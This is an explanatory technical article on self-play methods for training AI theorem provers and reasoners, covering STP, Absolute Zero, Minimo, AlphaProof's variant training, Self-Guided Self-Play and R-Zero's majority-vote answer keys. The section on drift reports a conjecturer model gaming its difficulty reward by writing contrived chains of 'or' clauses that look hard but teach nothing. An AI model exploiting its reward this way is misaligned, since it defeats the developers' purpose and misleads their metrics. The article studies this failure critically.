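| Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if the prover always fails | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero: 1 minus twice the distance from p to 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| STP: keep if p is above 0 and at most 1/4 | Discard | Keep | Discard | Discard |

In R-Zero, p is instead the share of the prover's answers that match its most common answer, which may be wrong. This share can't be 0, since at least one answer always matches. A question earns the full reward if the prover gives the same wrong answer half the time. Absolute Zero and STP don't have this problem because they check answers by running a program or using a proof assistant.

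There is a reasonable argument for R-Zero's choice of 1/2. When developers subtract the average reward before training, a success counts as 1 − p and a failure as −p. The average square of these numbers is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This measures how strongly the attempts change the model, and it is largest at p = 1/2. At p = 1/8 it is less than half as large. But a problem that the prover solves half the time will soon be too easy, while a problem at 1/8 can remain useful for longer. The few proofs found for the harder problem are also more likely to contain something the prover hasn't mastered.

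Absolute Zero's rule appears to favor problems that are almost impossible, because 1 − p is largest when p is just above 0. In practice it doesn't, because the system has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. If all n attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the estimate is 0 and the conjecturer gets nothing. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.07 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.53 for one with a pass rate of 1/8. The average reward is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26 with eight attempts, and at about 0.11 with 32. Changing the number of attempts therefore also changes the difficulty of the problems that the conjecturer is trained to produce, even if the reward formula stays the same.

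STP's cutoff is similarly imprecise. A conjecture with a true pass rate of 1/8 has a 97% chance of being proved in one to eight of 32 attempts, while one with a true pass rate of 0.001 has a 3% chance. Some of the selected conjectures will therefore be much harder than their measured pass rates suggest, but these are rare enough that they probably do little harm.

### Absolute Zero: problems with answers from a program

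Absolute Zero avoids the need for an answer key by writing its problems in Python. A single model serves as both conjecturer and prover. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. Take a program that computes n² + n, with the input 12 and the output 156:

- In a deduction problem, the prover sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
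- In an abduction problem, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that works. Both 12 and −13 are correct, so the checker runs the program on the prover's answer instead of comparing it with the original input.
- In an induction problem, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The checker tests the result on pairs that the prover hasn't seen.

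The conjecturer doesn't have to solve its own deduction problems, because Python computes the answers. Before using a problem, the system checks that the program runs without errors and avoids certain unsafe packages. It also runs the program twice to check that the output doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and supplied no other problems or solutions. But the underlying language model had already been trained on a great deal of human-written text.

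Practice on small programs evidently improved the models' ability to solve written mathematics problems. On standard mathematics benchmarks, which contain no problems of the kind the models practiced on, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 27.5% to 38.4%. The average score of a version specialized for code rose from 23.9% to 39.1%.

The paper's headline result is that the method beat models trained on human-curated problems on the average of coding and mathematics scores. On mathematics alone, three of the four comparison models trained on curated mathematics problems did better, averaging 41.6% to 45.8%. So the method is a good option when there are no suitable problems to train on, but this experiment gives no reason to discard suitable problems when they are available.

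Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 27.5% |
| Deduction problems only | 32.0% |
| Conjecturer doesn't see earlier problems | 33.1% |
| No induction problems | 33.3% |
| Only the prover role is trained | 36.0% |
| Full system | 38.4% |

In the version that trains only the prover role, the conjecturer just writes problems when asked, with no reward for difficulty. This version still gained 8.5 points, compared with 10.9 for the full system. The system lost about five points without the step that shows the conjecturer earlier problems and asks for something different. In this experiment, at least, variety mattered more than a reward for the right difficulty. The researchers conclude that training the conjecturer may not be the most important part for now. They tested only one model,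 so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

Other systems pair a conjecturer with a stricter checker. GAR (generative adversarial reinforcement learning, 2026) trains a problem writer and a Lean prover against each other, so that the problems become harder as the prover improves. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, where the problems are formal specifications for programs, adjusting the proposals to the solver's ability was essential to the gains. The value of aiming for a particular difficulty seems to depend on the system, perhaps because only some models already write suitable problems when asked.

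### Starting from the axioms

STP and Absolute Zero start with language models already trained on a lot of mathematics. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) instead presents Minimo, a system that starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory).

An untrained network produces gibberish, so Minimo restricts it to symbols that can continue a valid statement. Every conjecture is therefore well formed, though usually false or too hard for the prover. In each of five rounds, the system wrote 200 conjectures and searched for proofs. At first it proved 10–20% of them.

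Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. While trying to prove the false statement 2 + 1 = 0, it may well derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then relabels that part of the search as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which Poesia and colleagues call hindsight relabeling. One search can yield hundreds of new true statements with proofs, and both the conjecturer and the prover train on them. Without relabeling, the conjecturer soon produced only easy problems.

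Minimo measures a statement's difficulty by the probability that the current model assigns to the proof it found, rather than by a pass rate. Statements with the least likely 10% of proofs are labeled hard, those with the most likely 50% trivial, and the rest easy. The conjecturer trains on statements with these labels and can then generate hard ones on request. Because the labels are relative to the latest batch, new statements have to be harder over time to get the same label.

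The prover improved. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5 within five rounds, and the longest from 4 to 9. The prover also got better at human-written theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. In arithmetic, only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

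But the conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. The one with the nine-step proof is about a group with identity element e:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Both sides are e multiplied by itself a different number of times. Poesia and colleagues say Minimo pads statements like this because it can't save a theorem and use it later. Every proof has to start from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer. This puts deep theorems out of reach, so padding a statement is the easiest way to make a problem difficult.

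In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) let their system build such a library, though only for propositional logic. The system starts with three axioms and one rule: from X and "X implies Y", conclude Y. At first it combines axioms at random, and whatever it derives is a theorem by construction. It then uses these theorems as goals and learns to prove them again, without a separate conjecturer. As in Minimo, an attempt that misses its goal but proves something else still provides training data.

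After each of the first five rounds, the system adds a few theorems to its library, where a later proof can use each of them in a single step. It first drops any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, "A implies A" makes "(A implies B) implies (A implies B)" unnecessary. It then favors theorems that it has trouble proving again. If it tried to reprove a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates the success rate as

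(m + 1) / (n + 2).

A theorem proved once in ten tries scores 0.17, while one that failed its only try scores 0.33, so one unlucky attempt isn't enough to rank a theorem as difficult. Saving the difficult theorems is sensible for a library, since there is little point in storing one that the system can easily prove again.

The final library had 38 theorems, chosen from tens of thousands. Ota and colleagues' system ran more than a million short searches and proved nine of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, solved about seven with only one attempt at each, so the comparison is uneven. GPT-5 solved more of the problems when it could use the 38 theorems as lemmas, which is a more informative result. One of the theorems that helped is the familiar rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Others have no obvious use, and a person might well have left them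 out.

These experiments show that a loop can start without any human examples, but they are tiny by the standards of Lean provers. A computer can decide whether a statement of propositional logic is true by trying every combination of truth values, which is impossible for most of mathematics. It is not yet known whether a library chosen this way would still help in a richer subject with many more theorems to choose from.

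### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a prover and a conjecturer can keep expanding what the prover knows. Their work is mathematical, with no experiments. They represent theorems as points in a graph, with edges between theorems of similar difficulty. They fix a success rate p, and two theorems can share an edge only if every prover of the type being trained has success rates on them that differ by at most p/2.

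The conjecturer takes a theorem and moves to a random neighbor. One round works like this:

1. Train the prover on a batch of theorems with known proofs, until its success rate is at least p on all but a small share ε of the batch.
2. Replace each theorem with a random neighbor.
3. Search for proofs of the new theorems. A neighbor of a theorem with success rate at least p has a success rate of at least p/2, so this doesn't take long. With p = 1/2, 16 attempts find a proof 99% of the time.
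4. Discard the theorems on which the prover's success rate is too low and train on the rest.

The loop can go on forever, but it may only wander among theorems it already knows. To rule this out, Chen and Li need the graph to be infinite and well connected. Take any finite set of theorems and add up the number of neighbors that each one has. The condition is that the edges leading out of the set always amount to at least a fixed fraction, 1/κ, of this total, however large the set is. (This is for a conjecturer that picks every neighbor with equal probability. The general version uses weighted edges.)

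A branching tree satisfies the condition. Suppose each theorem has three neighbors and no path returns to its starting point without retracing its steps. In a connected set of k theorems, the neighbor counts add up to 3k. Each of the k − 1 edges inside the set is counted twice, which accounts for 2(k − 1) of that total. The remaining k + 2 come from edges leading out of the set. This is more than a third of the total, so κ = 3 works.

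A chain, in which each theorem has one neighbor on either side, fails. The degrees of k consecutive theorems add up to 2k, but only two edges lead out of the group. The resulting fraction, 1/k, falls toward zero as k grows, and a random walk spends more and more of its time on theorems it has already visited.

If the condition holds and ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems that the prover can prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

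[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ.

For the tree, ε has to be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. With ε = 1%, the formula guarantees growth of about 10% per round, so the number doubles about every seven rounds. If the graph is less well connected, κ is larger, so the guaranteed growth is slower and the training has to be more reliable.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The theory assumes that the conjecturer can list a theorem's neighbors, but for a real prover it is hard to know which theorems these are. A Lean prover that had learned only `rfl` would always succeed on n + 0 = n and always fail on 0 + n = n, so the two can't be neighbors if the theory is to cover such provers. When a language model writes a variant of a theorem, the variant may differ greatly in difficulty or even be false. The graph contains only true statements, but up to 53% of the conjectures in STP's Isabelle run went unproved,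 and some of these were presumably false.

Nobody has shown that real theorems form a well-connected graph either. Chen and Li illustrate what neighbors might look like with a family of problems that ask for the exponent a, given gᵃ. Multiplying gᵃ by g turns the problem for a into the problem for a + 1, so these two problems are neighbors and the graph is a ring. The ring meets their requirements for neighbors but not for growth, because a large ring is much like a chain.

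The training assumption is also generous, because it supposes that the prover reaches the required success rate in every round after seeing a fixed number of examples, however far the theorems have moved from the starting point. Chen and Li justify this with standard results about learning from random samples. But those results concern one fixed type of model, and in practice such a model has limited capacity and may forget old techniques while learning new ones.

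In other ways the theory is too pessimistic. Its conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover's performance, whereas STP's learns from the prover's results in every round. It also works from one theorem at a time. A mathematician would immediately infer "X implies Z" from "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z", but the model has no step that combines two theorems. Chen and Li mention both limitations. A real system could therefore grow even where the theory's guarantee doesn't apply.

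The most important limitation is that the theory counts theorems without regard to their value. Minimo could keep lengthening its statement about e forever, and each version would add one to the count. Chen and Li recognize this and propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. A prover whose theorems are all variations on a single idea will have fewer new theorems within reach than one with the same number of more varied theorems.

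A modified version of the conjecturer favors neighbors that lead to a wider range of theorems. This helps most clearly when theorems form tight clusters. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, all neighbors of one another, and each theorem also has one neighbor in each of four other clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbors at random leaves its cluster about 0.4% of the time, while the modified version leaves about 80% of the time and so explores the whole graph far sooner. STP's filter and reweighting serve a similar purpose, but they rely on rules of thumb and the theory doesn't cover them.

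Even a conjecturer that explores the graph this efficiently is not directed toward any particular theorem. Growth can stay exponential without ever reaching the theorem the developer wants to prove, because the graph is infinite. STP's reweighting gives the conjecturer some direction by favoring conjectures that resemble unproved statements, but a conjecture that resembles a difficult theorem may not help prove it.

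## Generating practice problems for a theorem that resists proof

When a prover fails every time it attempts a theorem, a developer can generate easier problems related to it, train the prover on the ones it solves, and then return to the original. Mathematicians have long worked this way. Hubert and colleagues cite George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to mathematical problem solving, as the inspiration for AlphaProof's version.

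For example, suppose the target problem is to prove that

a² + b² + c² < 2(ab + bc + ca)

whenever a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. This is much easier than the theorems these systems struggle with, but it has the usual kinds of variants:

| Kind of variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Special case | The same inequality for triangles with a = b |
| Lemma | a² < a(b + c) |
| Generalization | The corresponding inequality for the four sides of a quadrilateral |
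| Changed hypothesis | The same inequality for any positive a, b and c |

Adding the lemma to the matching statements for b and c proves the theorem. The last variant is false, because when a = b = 1 and c = 5, the left side is 27 and the right side is 22. Disproving it is still useful practice, since the counterexample shows that any proof of the theorem has to use the triangle condition.

### AlphaProof's training on variants

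Hubert and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning, because the training happens after the prover has been given the theorem it has to prove. They produce the variants in four steps:

1. Gemini reads the target theorem along with sample variants of other problems, drawn from a set of 791 pairs. Different prompts ask it to simplify, generalize, propose a lemma or find an analogy. Some ask for a whole group of variants, such as the steps of a possible proof.
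2. A program makes small, systematic changes to the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion.
3. Lean removes variants that are not well formed.
4. The most promising variants go back to Gemini as starting points for more. After up to 15 repetitions, the system removes duplicates.

This process yields hundreds of thousands of variants of one theorem. In step 4, one sign that a variant is promising is that its text closely resembles the target's. This measure is crude, since changing a single symbol can make a theorem trivial or false. AlphaProof can still handle some bad variants because it tries both to prove and to disprove them.

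A copy of the trained prover then goes through AlphaProof's main loop again, with the target and its variants as the only problems. For this run, Hubert and colleagues took 25% of the training data from a fixed collection of proofs, up from 10%, and added proofs from the main loop to the human ones in that collection. Search budgets also grow much faster. A problem starts with 125 search steps, and every recent failure doubles that number, so five failures raise it to 4,000. In the main loop, five failures raise the budget from 250 to about 550. The system stops working on the variants once it has proved the target.

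The scores below are for held-out problems. The computing budget is an average per problem:

| Method | Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about 38 more of the 258 olympiad problems than with search alone, and about 32 more of the 189 Putnam problems. Most of the olympiad gain came from the first 50 TPU-days, but most of the Putnam gain came later.

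Some subjects benefited much more than others. In olympiad algebra, the score rose from 53.1% to 72.6%, while in combinatorics it rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, or about five more problems out of 77. Combinatorics was also the weakest subject for AlphaProof's translator, so the prover had probably practiced on fewer good combinatorics problems beforehand.

At 500 TPU-days per problem, the olympiad test alone used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 of the main training loop. Each problem got 1,000 times the budget of the 12-hour searches, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computing. Between two minutes and 12 hours, each tenfold increase in the search budget had added about four percentage points. If search alone had kept improving at that rate, it would have reached about 56% on the olympiad problems and 53% on the Putnam problems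 with 500 TPU-days. These estimates are probably too high, since search tends to have diminishing returns. But a search with the same budget would be a fairer comparison, and the variants' advantage over it could be only a few points.

It is also unclear how specific the training was to each theorem. For the benchmark tests, the team pooled the variants of many target problems and trained on them together, so practice for one theorem may have helped with another.

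At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of this training on each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, and both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

That was in July 2024, and newer systems have since overtaken AlphaProof. In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues' agent Eureka proved nearly all of PutnamBench for less than a dollar per problem, without training on variants, so contest problems no longer require hundreds of TPU-days of special training. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization now lists research results such as Wang and Zahl's theorem on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, though writing a known proof in Lean is a different task from finding one. Training on variants is still of interest for theorems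 that current provers can't prove.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

During AlphaProof's training on variants, the prover learns but the conjecturer, Gemini, does not. Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which Bailey and colleagues published in April 2026, trains both, and works on thousands of target problems at once. It has three roles, each of which starts as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B:

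- The prover attempts the target problems and the practice problems.
- The conjecturer reads a target that the prover hasn't solved and writes a simpler lemma or related theorem that should help prove it.
- The guide reads the target and the new problem, and scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. It does not train during the loop.

The original model was so specialized in writing Lean proofs that it followed other instructions poorly. As a guide, it gave its score in the right format only 54.7% of the time. The researchers therefore trained the guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised this to over 99%. The conjecturer started at 51.5%, but they didn't give it this extra training because its training in the loop would fix the problem.

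In each round, the conjecturer writes one practice problem for every unsolved target. The prover makes eight attempts at each practice problem and each target, including targets it has already solved. The conjecturer's reward is

difficulty score × guide score.

The difficulty score is 1 minus the pass rate. It is 0 if all eight attempts fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round. To get the guide score, the guide rates three things: relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the problem has unnecessary hypotheses and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

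relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

or 0 if that comes out negative. The maximum is 8.

Here is how the formula would treat some possible practice problems. The prover solves each of them in two of eight attempts, except for the copy of the target, which it can't solve. (The researchers rescale the rewards in each round to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change their order.)

| Practice problem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward |
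|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lemma that helps with the target | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Relevant but cluttered statement | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Clear statement unrelated to the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant, but with many unrelated "or" clauses | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The reward multiplies the two scores, so a problem has to do reasonably well on both. If it added them, a badly contrived problem could still earn a good reward for being hard. But a clear statement that has nothing to do with the target still gets half the maximum guide score, the same as a relevant but cluttered one. The problems may stay on topic mainly because the prompt contains the target, not because of the guide.

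The researchers took their 3,323 targets from Goedel-Pset. They first removed problems that two older provers found easy and statements that one of them could disprove. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random and used GPT-5 mini to filter out impossible ones, but told it to keep statements with contradictory hypotheses, since these are technically provable. Some of the targets may therefore be vacuously true, like the faulty CombiBench problem about periodic words.

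The researchers track the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the prover has solved at least once during training. SGS stayed ahead of their best method without a conjecturer throughout, and within 80 rounds it passed the highest rate they estimated that method could ever reach. It also overtook Dong and Ma's STP on the same problems after about a million attempts.

SGS solved almost 10% of the targets that the best method without a conjecturer never solved, but this result somewhat overstates its advantage. The researchers defined that group by what one run of the other method had failed to solve, so that run scores zero on it by construction. A second run would probably have solved a few of them by luck. SGS also had twice as many attempts. Its steady lead on the full set of targets is better evidence of its advantage.

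### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of SGS removed:

| Version | Targets solved | What the conjecturer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Most | Problems similar in length and form to the targets |
| No guide | Slightly fewer | Increasingly long chains of "or" clauses |
| Conjecturer not trained | Fewer, but more than with no conjecturer | Problems that the prover soon mastered |
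| No target in the prompt, no guide | About the same as with no conjecturer | Many problems of suitable difficulty that didn't help |

In the version without a target, the conjecturer was prompted for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics and rewarded only for difficulty. It learned to write many problems that were hard but solvable for the prover, yet practicing on them didn't help the prover solve any more of the targets. The version without a guide used the same reward but showed the conjecturer a target, and it did much better, so the difference must come from the prompt.

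Relevance may not explain the whole gain, however. Showing the conjecturer a different target each time also varies its prompt, whereas the other version always used the same one, so part of the gain could come from the greater variety. Giving the conjecturer random theorems unrelated to the targets would help separate the two explanations.

*GASP* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for programming problems. It argues that problems can be hard without being informative, and it ties the generated problems to real questions that are especially difficult for the model.

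When the researchers left the conjecturer untrained, it kept generating the same sort of problem. As the prover improved, fewer of these problems were hard enough to be useful, and eventually the prover was training on little besides the targets. Bailey and colleagues compare the untrained conjecturer to AlphaProof, which also uses a fixed model to generate variants. But AlphaProof starts with hundreds of thousands of variants of each theorem, while their conjecturer generates one per round for about 200 rounds. At AlphaProof's scale, a fixed conjecturer would take much longer to run out of useful problems, so this result is not strong evidence against AlphaProof's approach.

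### Drift toward contrived questions

In the version without a guide, the problems looked reasonable for about the first 4 million attempts, but then the conjecturer began to write long conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". Eventually over 80% of its problems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's.

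Bailey and colleagues describe a typical contrast from round 195, for a target about the side lengths of a triangle. The full system wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the lengths, an assumption that a proof by cases needs. Without the guide, the conjecturer produced a convoluted chain of alternatives. These invented examples show the same contrast for the triangle inequality above (∨ means "or"):

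```lean
theorem useful (a b c : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c)
    (h : c < a + b) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 < 2 * (a*b + b*c + c*a) := by
  sorry

theorem contrived (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (h : c < a + b) :
    a*b*c = 0 ∨ a^2 + b^2 < a*b ∨ (a + b)^3 < c^3 ∨
      c^2 < c*(a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The useful problem is the target with the sides listed from shortest to longest. It is a little simpler because the order guarantees two of the three triangle conditions. Solving it almost finishes the target, since you can relabel the sides of any triangle to put them in order.

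In the contrived problem, the first three clauses are always false. The fourth is true, and multiplying both sides of c < a + b by c proves it. Proving one clause is enough to prove an "or" statement, so the only difficulty is choosing the right one. If the prover chooses at random and always completes the proof when it chooses correctly, its pass rate is 1/4 and the difficulty score is 0.75, the same as for a real lemma that it can prove one time in four. With seven false clauses instead of three, the score would rise to 0.875. A prover should soon learn to choose better than at random, but the conjecturer can respond by adding more clauses.

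This is a clear case of drift, in which the generated questions move away from useful mathematics over many rounds. The version without a guide gave the prover far more solvable problems to train on than the full system did, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the unguided version was better.

Short experiments could miss the problem because it appeared so late. Bailey and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers didn't see it because their runs were shorter. SGS did run for more than 230 rounds, nearly five times as many as STP's main Lean run, but STP generated about eight times as many tokens. STP's filter against long statements with short proofs may also have removed many practice problems of this kind.

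### How much the guide helps

The guide clearly prevented the chains of "or" clauses. Its effect on the number of targets solved is less certain. To estimate where each version would end up if training continued forever, the researchers fitted a curve to its cumulative solve rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, which is always an extrapolation. M is the number of attempts needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how quickly the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, the solve rate gets 91% of the way from R₀ to A after 10 × M attempts and 99% of the way after 99 × M.

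The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. The researchers checked the estimate by refitting the curve to random halves of the data from the main run. The resulting ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the researchers advise caution about smaller differences. The observed gap is a little larger, but both estimates have error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. In another check, leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by 1.6%.

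Refitting one run also can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, which is somewhat reassuring, but a cumulative solve rate never falls, so a lucky start can keep one version ahead for a long time. Running both versions several more times would be the best way to settle the question. Bailey and colleagues have released a separate script for each version, each of which can run on a single machine with eight H200 chips.

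The name Self-Guided Self-Play also slightly overstates how much the model guides itself. The researchers read the problems generated in a long trial run, looked for flaws, and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. The instructions explicitly mention chains of "or" clauses as one such flaw. A program that counted the clauses might have prevented this particular collapse just as well.

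The more ambitious main hypothesis is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a larger goal. The experiment can't test this separately, because removing the guide removes both its judgment of relevance and its penalty for complexity. Removing only one of them would be more informative.

Some further evidence suggests that the practice problems help. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the prover trained on more of a target's practice problems as it got closer to solving that target. Practice may have led to the proofs, but the same pattern would appear if the prover were getting better at that kind of mathematics in general, since it would then become able to solve both the target and the easier problems around it.

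The guide's judgment stays fixed while the prover improves. Bailey and colleagues expect this to limit the method on the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the prover learns. They suggest training the guide on the results, giving high scores to practice problems that were soon followed by a proof of the target.

### The comparison with a 671-billion-parameter model

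In the paper, SGS enabled a model with 7 billion parameters to solve more of the target theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a version almost 100 times as large, but the smaller model had many more attempts. The larger model made four attempts at each theorem. The smaller one made eight per round, or 1,600 over 200 rounds, and a theorem counted as solved if any of them succeeded. The smaller model was also training on those same theorems throughout.

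The formula for pass@k shows how much the extra attempts matter, even without any training:

| Pass rate | Chance of a proof in 4 attempts | Chance of a proof in 1,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 4% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 59% | More than 99.9% |

A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a theorem is more likely to solve it in 1,600 attempts than a model with a pass rate of 0.2 is in four. Bailey and colleagues reasonably call the larger model's score a yardstick, but the comparison does not show that the small prover had become the stronger model.

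The comparisons with other ways of using the small model are fairer. SGS solved more targets than either repeated sampling from the untrained model or training without a conjecturer. The trained prover's pass@8 on the targets also rose steadily. Lucky successes accumulating over rounds can't explain that rise, because each measurement counts only that round's eight attempts.

All of these scores are for the theorems the prover was practicing for. They are the right measure for someone who wants proofs of those theorems, but they don't show whether 200 rounds of practice also made the prover better at other theorems.

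## Training on answers the model chose by vote

In Self-Guided Self-Play, the conjecturer could drift toward pointless questions, but Lean checked every proof, so the prover never trained on an invalid one. Most questions in ordinary language have no formal statement or answer key. Some developers train on these questions by using a vote. The model answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it.

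A vote often picks the right answer. If a model gets a question right only 40% of the time but its wrong answers scatter over many values, the right answer will usually win. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake can win instead, because nothing in the loop checks whether the most common answer is correct.

### R-Zero step by step

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model and no problems at all. One copy becomes the conjecturer and the other the prover. A round goes like this:

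1. Train the conjecturer. It writes questions, and the current prover answers each one 10 times. The conjecturer earns the most when half of the answers match the most common one. It loses reward for near-duplicates. If a quarter of the batch consists of similar questions, for example, each of them loses 0.25 from a maximum of 1.
2. Vote. The conjecturer writes 8,000 new questions. The prover again answers each one 10 times, and its most common answer goes into the answer key.
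3. Filter. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the 10 answers match the voted answer.
4. Update the prover. It answers the remaining questions afresh and earns 1 for each answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

*R-Zero* reports that three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. The latest version of the paper gives three different final averages: 49.07, 49.12 and 49.93. The first fits the reported gain, but the main results table has 49.93 and a starting score of 42.57, which would make the gain 7.36 points. In the same table, a prover trained on questions from an untrained conjecturer reached 45.01, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on training the conjecturer.

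The team also asked two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, for their own answers to samples of the questions, and counted how often the voted answers agreed:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Voted answers right, according to GPT-4o | Voted answers right, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | Not reported | 42.2% |

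Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the answer key was most accurate. By the third round, between a third and a half of the key's answers were wrong, and in the fourth the score fell. The two judges' estimates differ by as much as 14 points, and both judges can be wrong, but both show the key getting less accurate. The questions were also getting harder. The first-round prover's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of the first round's questions but on only 47% of the third round's.

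The comparison between model sizes suggests that wrong answers in the key aren't the only cause of the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its voted answers were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 48.8% of its answers were right. The R-Zero team suspects that training only on a model's own output also does harm, by reducing variety or amplifying biases.

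Using separate models to write and answer the questions helped. When one model did both, its score peaked after one round, and by the third round only 32.6% of the answers it chose by vote were correct.

### How a wrong answer spreads

A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h because it spends twice as long at the lower speed, but the tempting answer is 45 km/h.

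Suppose the correct answer is 40, but the prover answers 45 in 60% of samples and 40 in the rest. In a typical batch of ten attempts, six end in 45, so 45 wins the vote. The average reward is 0.6, and subtracting it, as is usual, leaves 0.4 for each attempt that ended in 45 and −0.6 for each that ended in 40. A true answer key would have given −0.4 and 0.6, so the vote has exactly reversed the training signal. In the formula for the share of kept attempts that are correct, this is the worst possible checker, since it rejects every correct attempt and accepts every wrong one.

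The next round starts from a model that says 45 more often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast this can go. Their training objective rewards agreement with the vote and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If the voted answer has share p, the best response to this objective raises its share to

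pk / (pk + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β).

In other words, the odds in favor of the voted answer grow by a factor of k. A real update goes only part of the way. Taking k = 2 for illustration, and assuming that 45 wins every vote, the prover changes as follows:

| Rounds of training | Samples that say 45 | Samples that say 40 | Chance that 45 wins the next vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 73% |
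| 1 | 75% | 25% | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | More than 99.9% |

The first vote matters a great deal because the answer 40 still has a 27% chance of winning it. If it wins, the same update would raise its share from 40% to 57%, making it the most common answer. After two rounds of wrong votes, 40 is very unlikely to recover the lead.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by an unlucky sample from errors caused by a model whose most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples removes only the first kind. On this question, with 101 answers instead of nine, the wrong answer, 45, would be more likely to win the opening vote, doing so about 98% of the time.

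The majority answer is also wrong most often on harder questions, where a loop has the most room to improve the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, across benchmarks, the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

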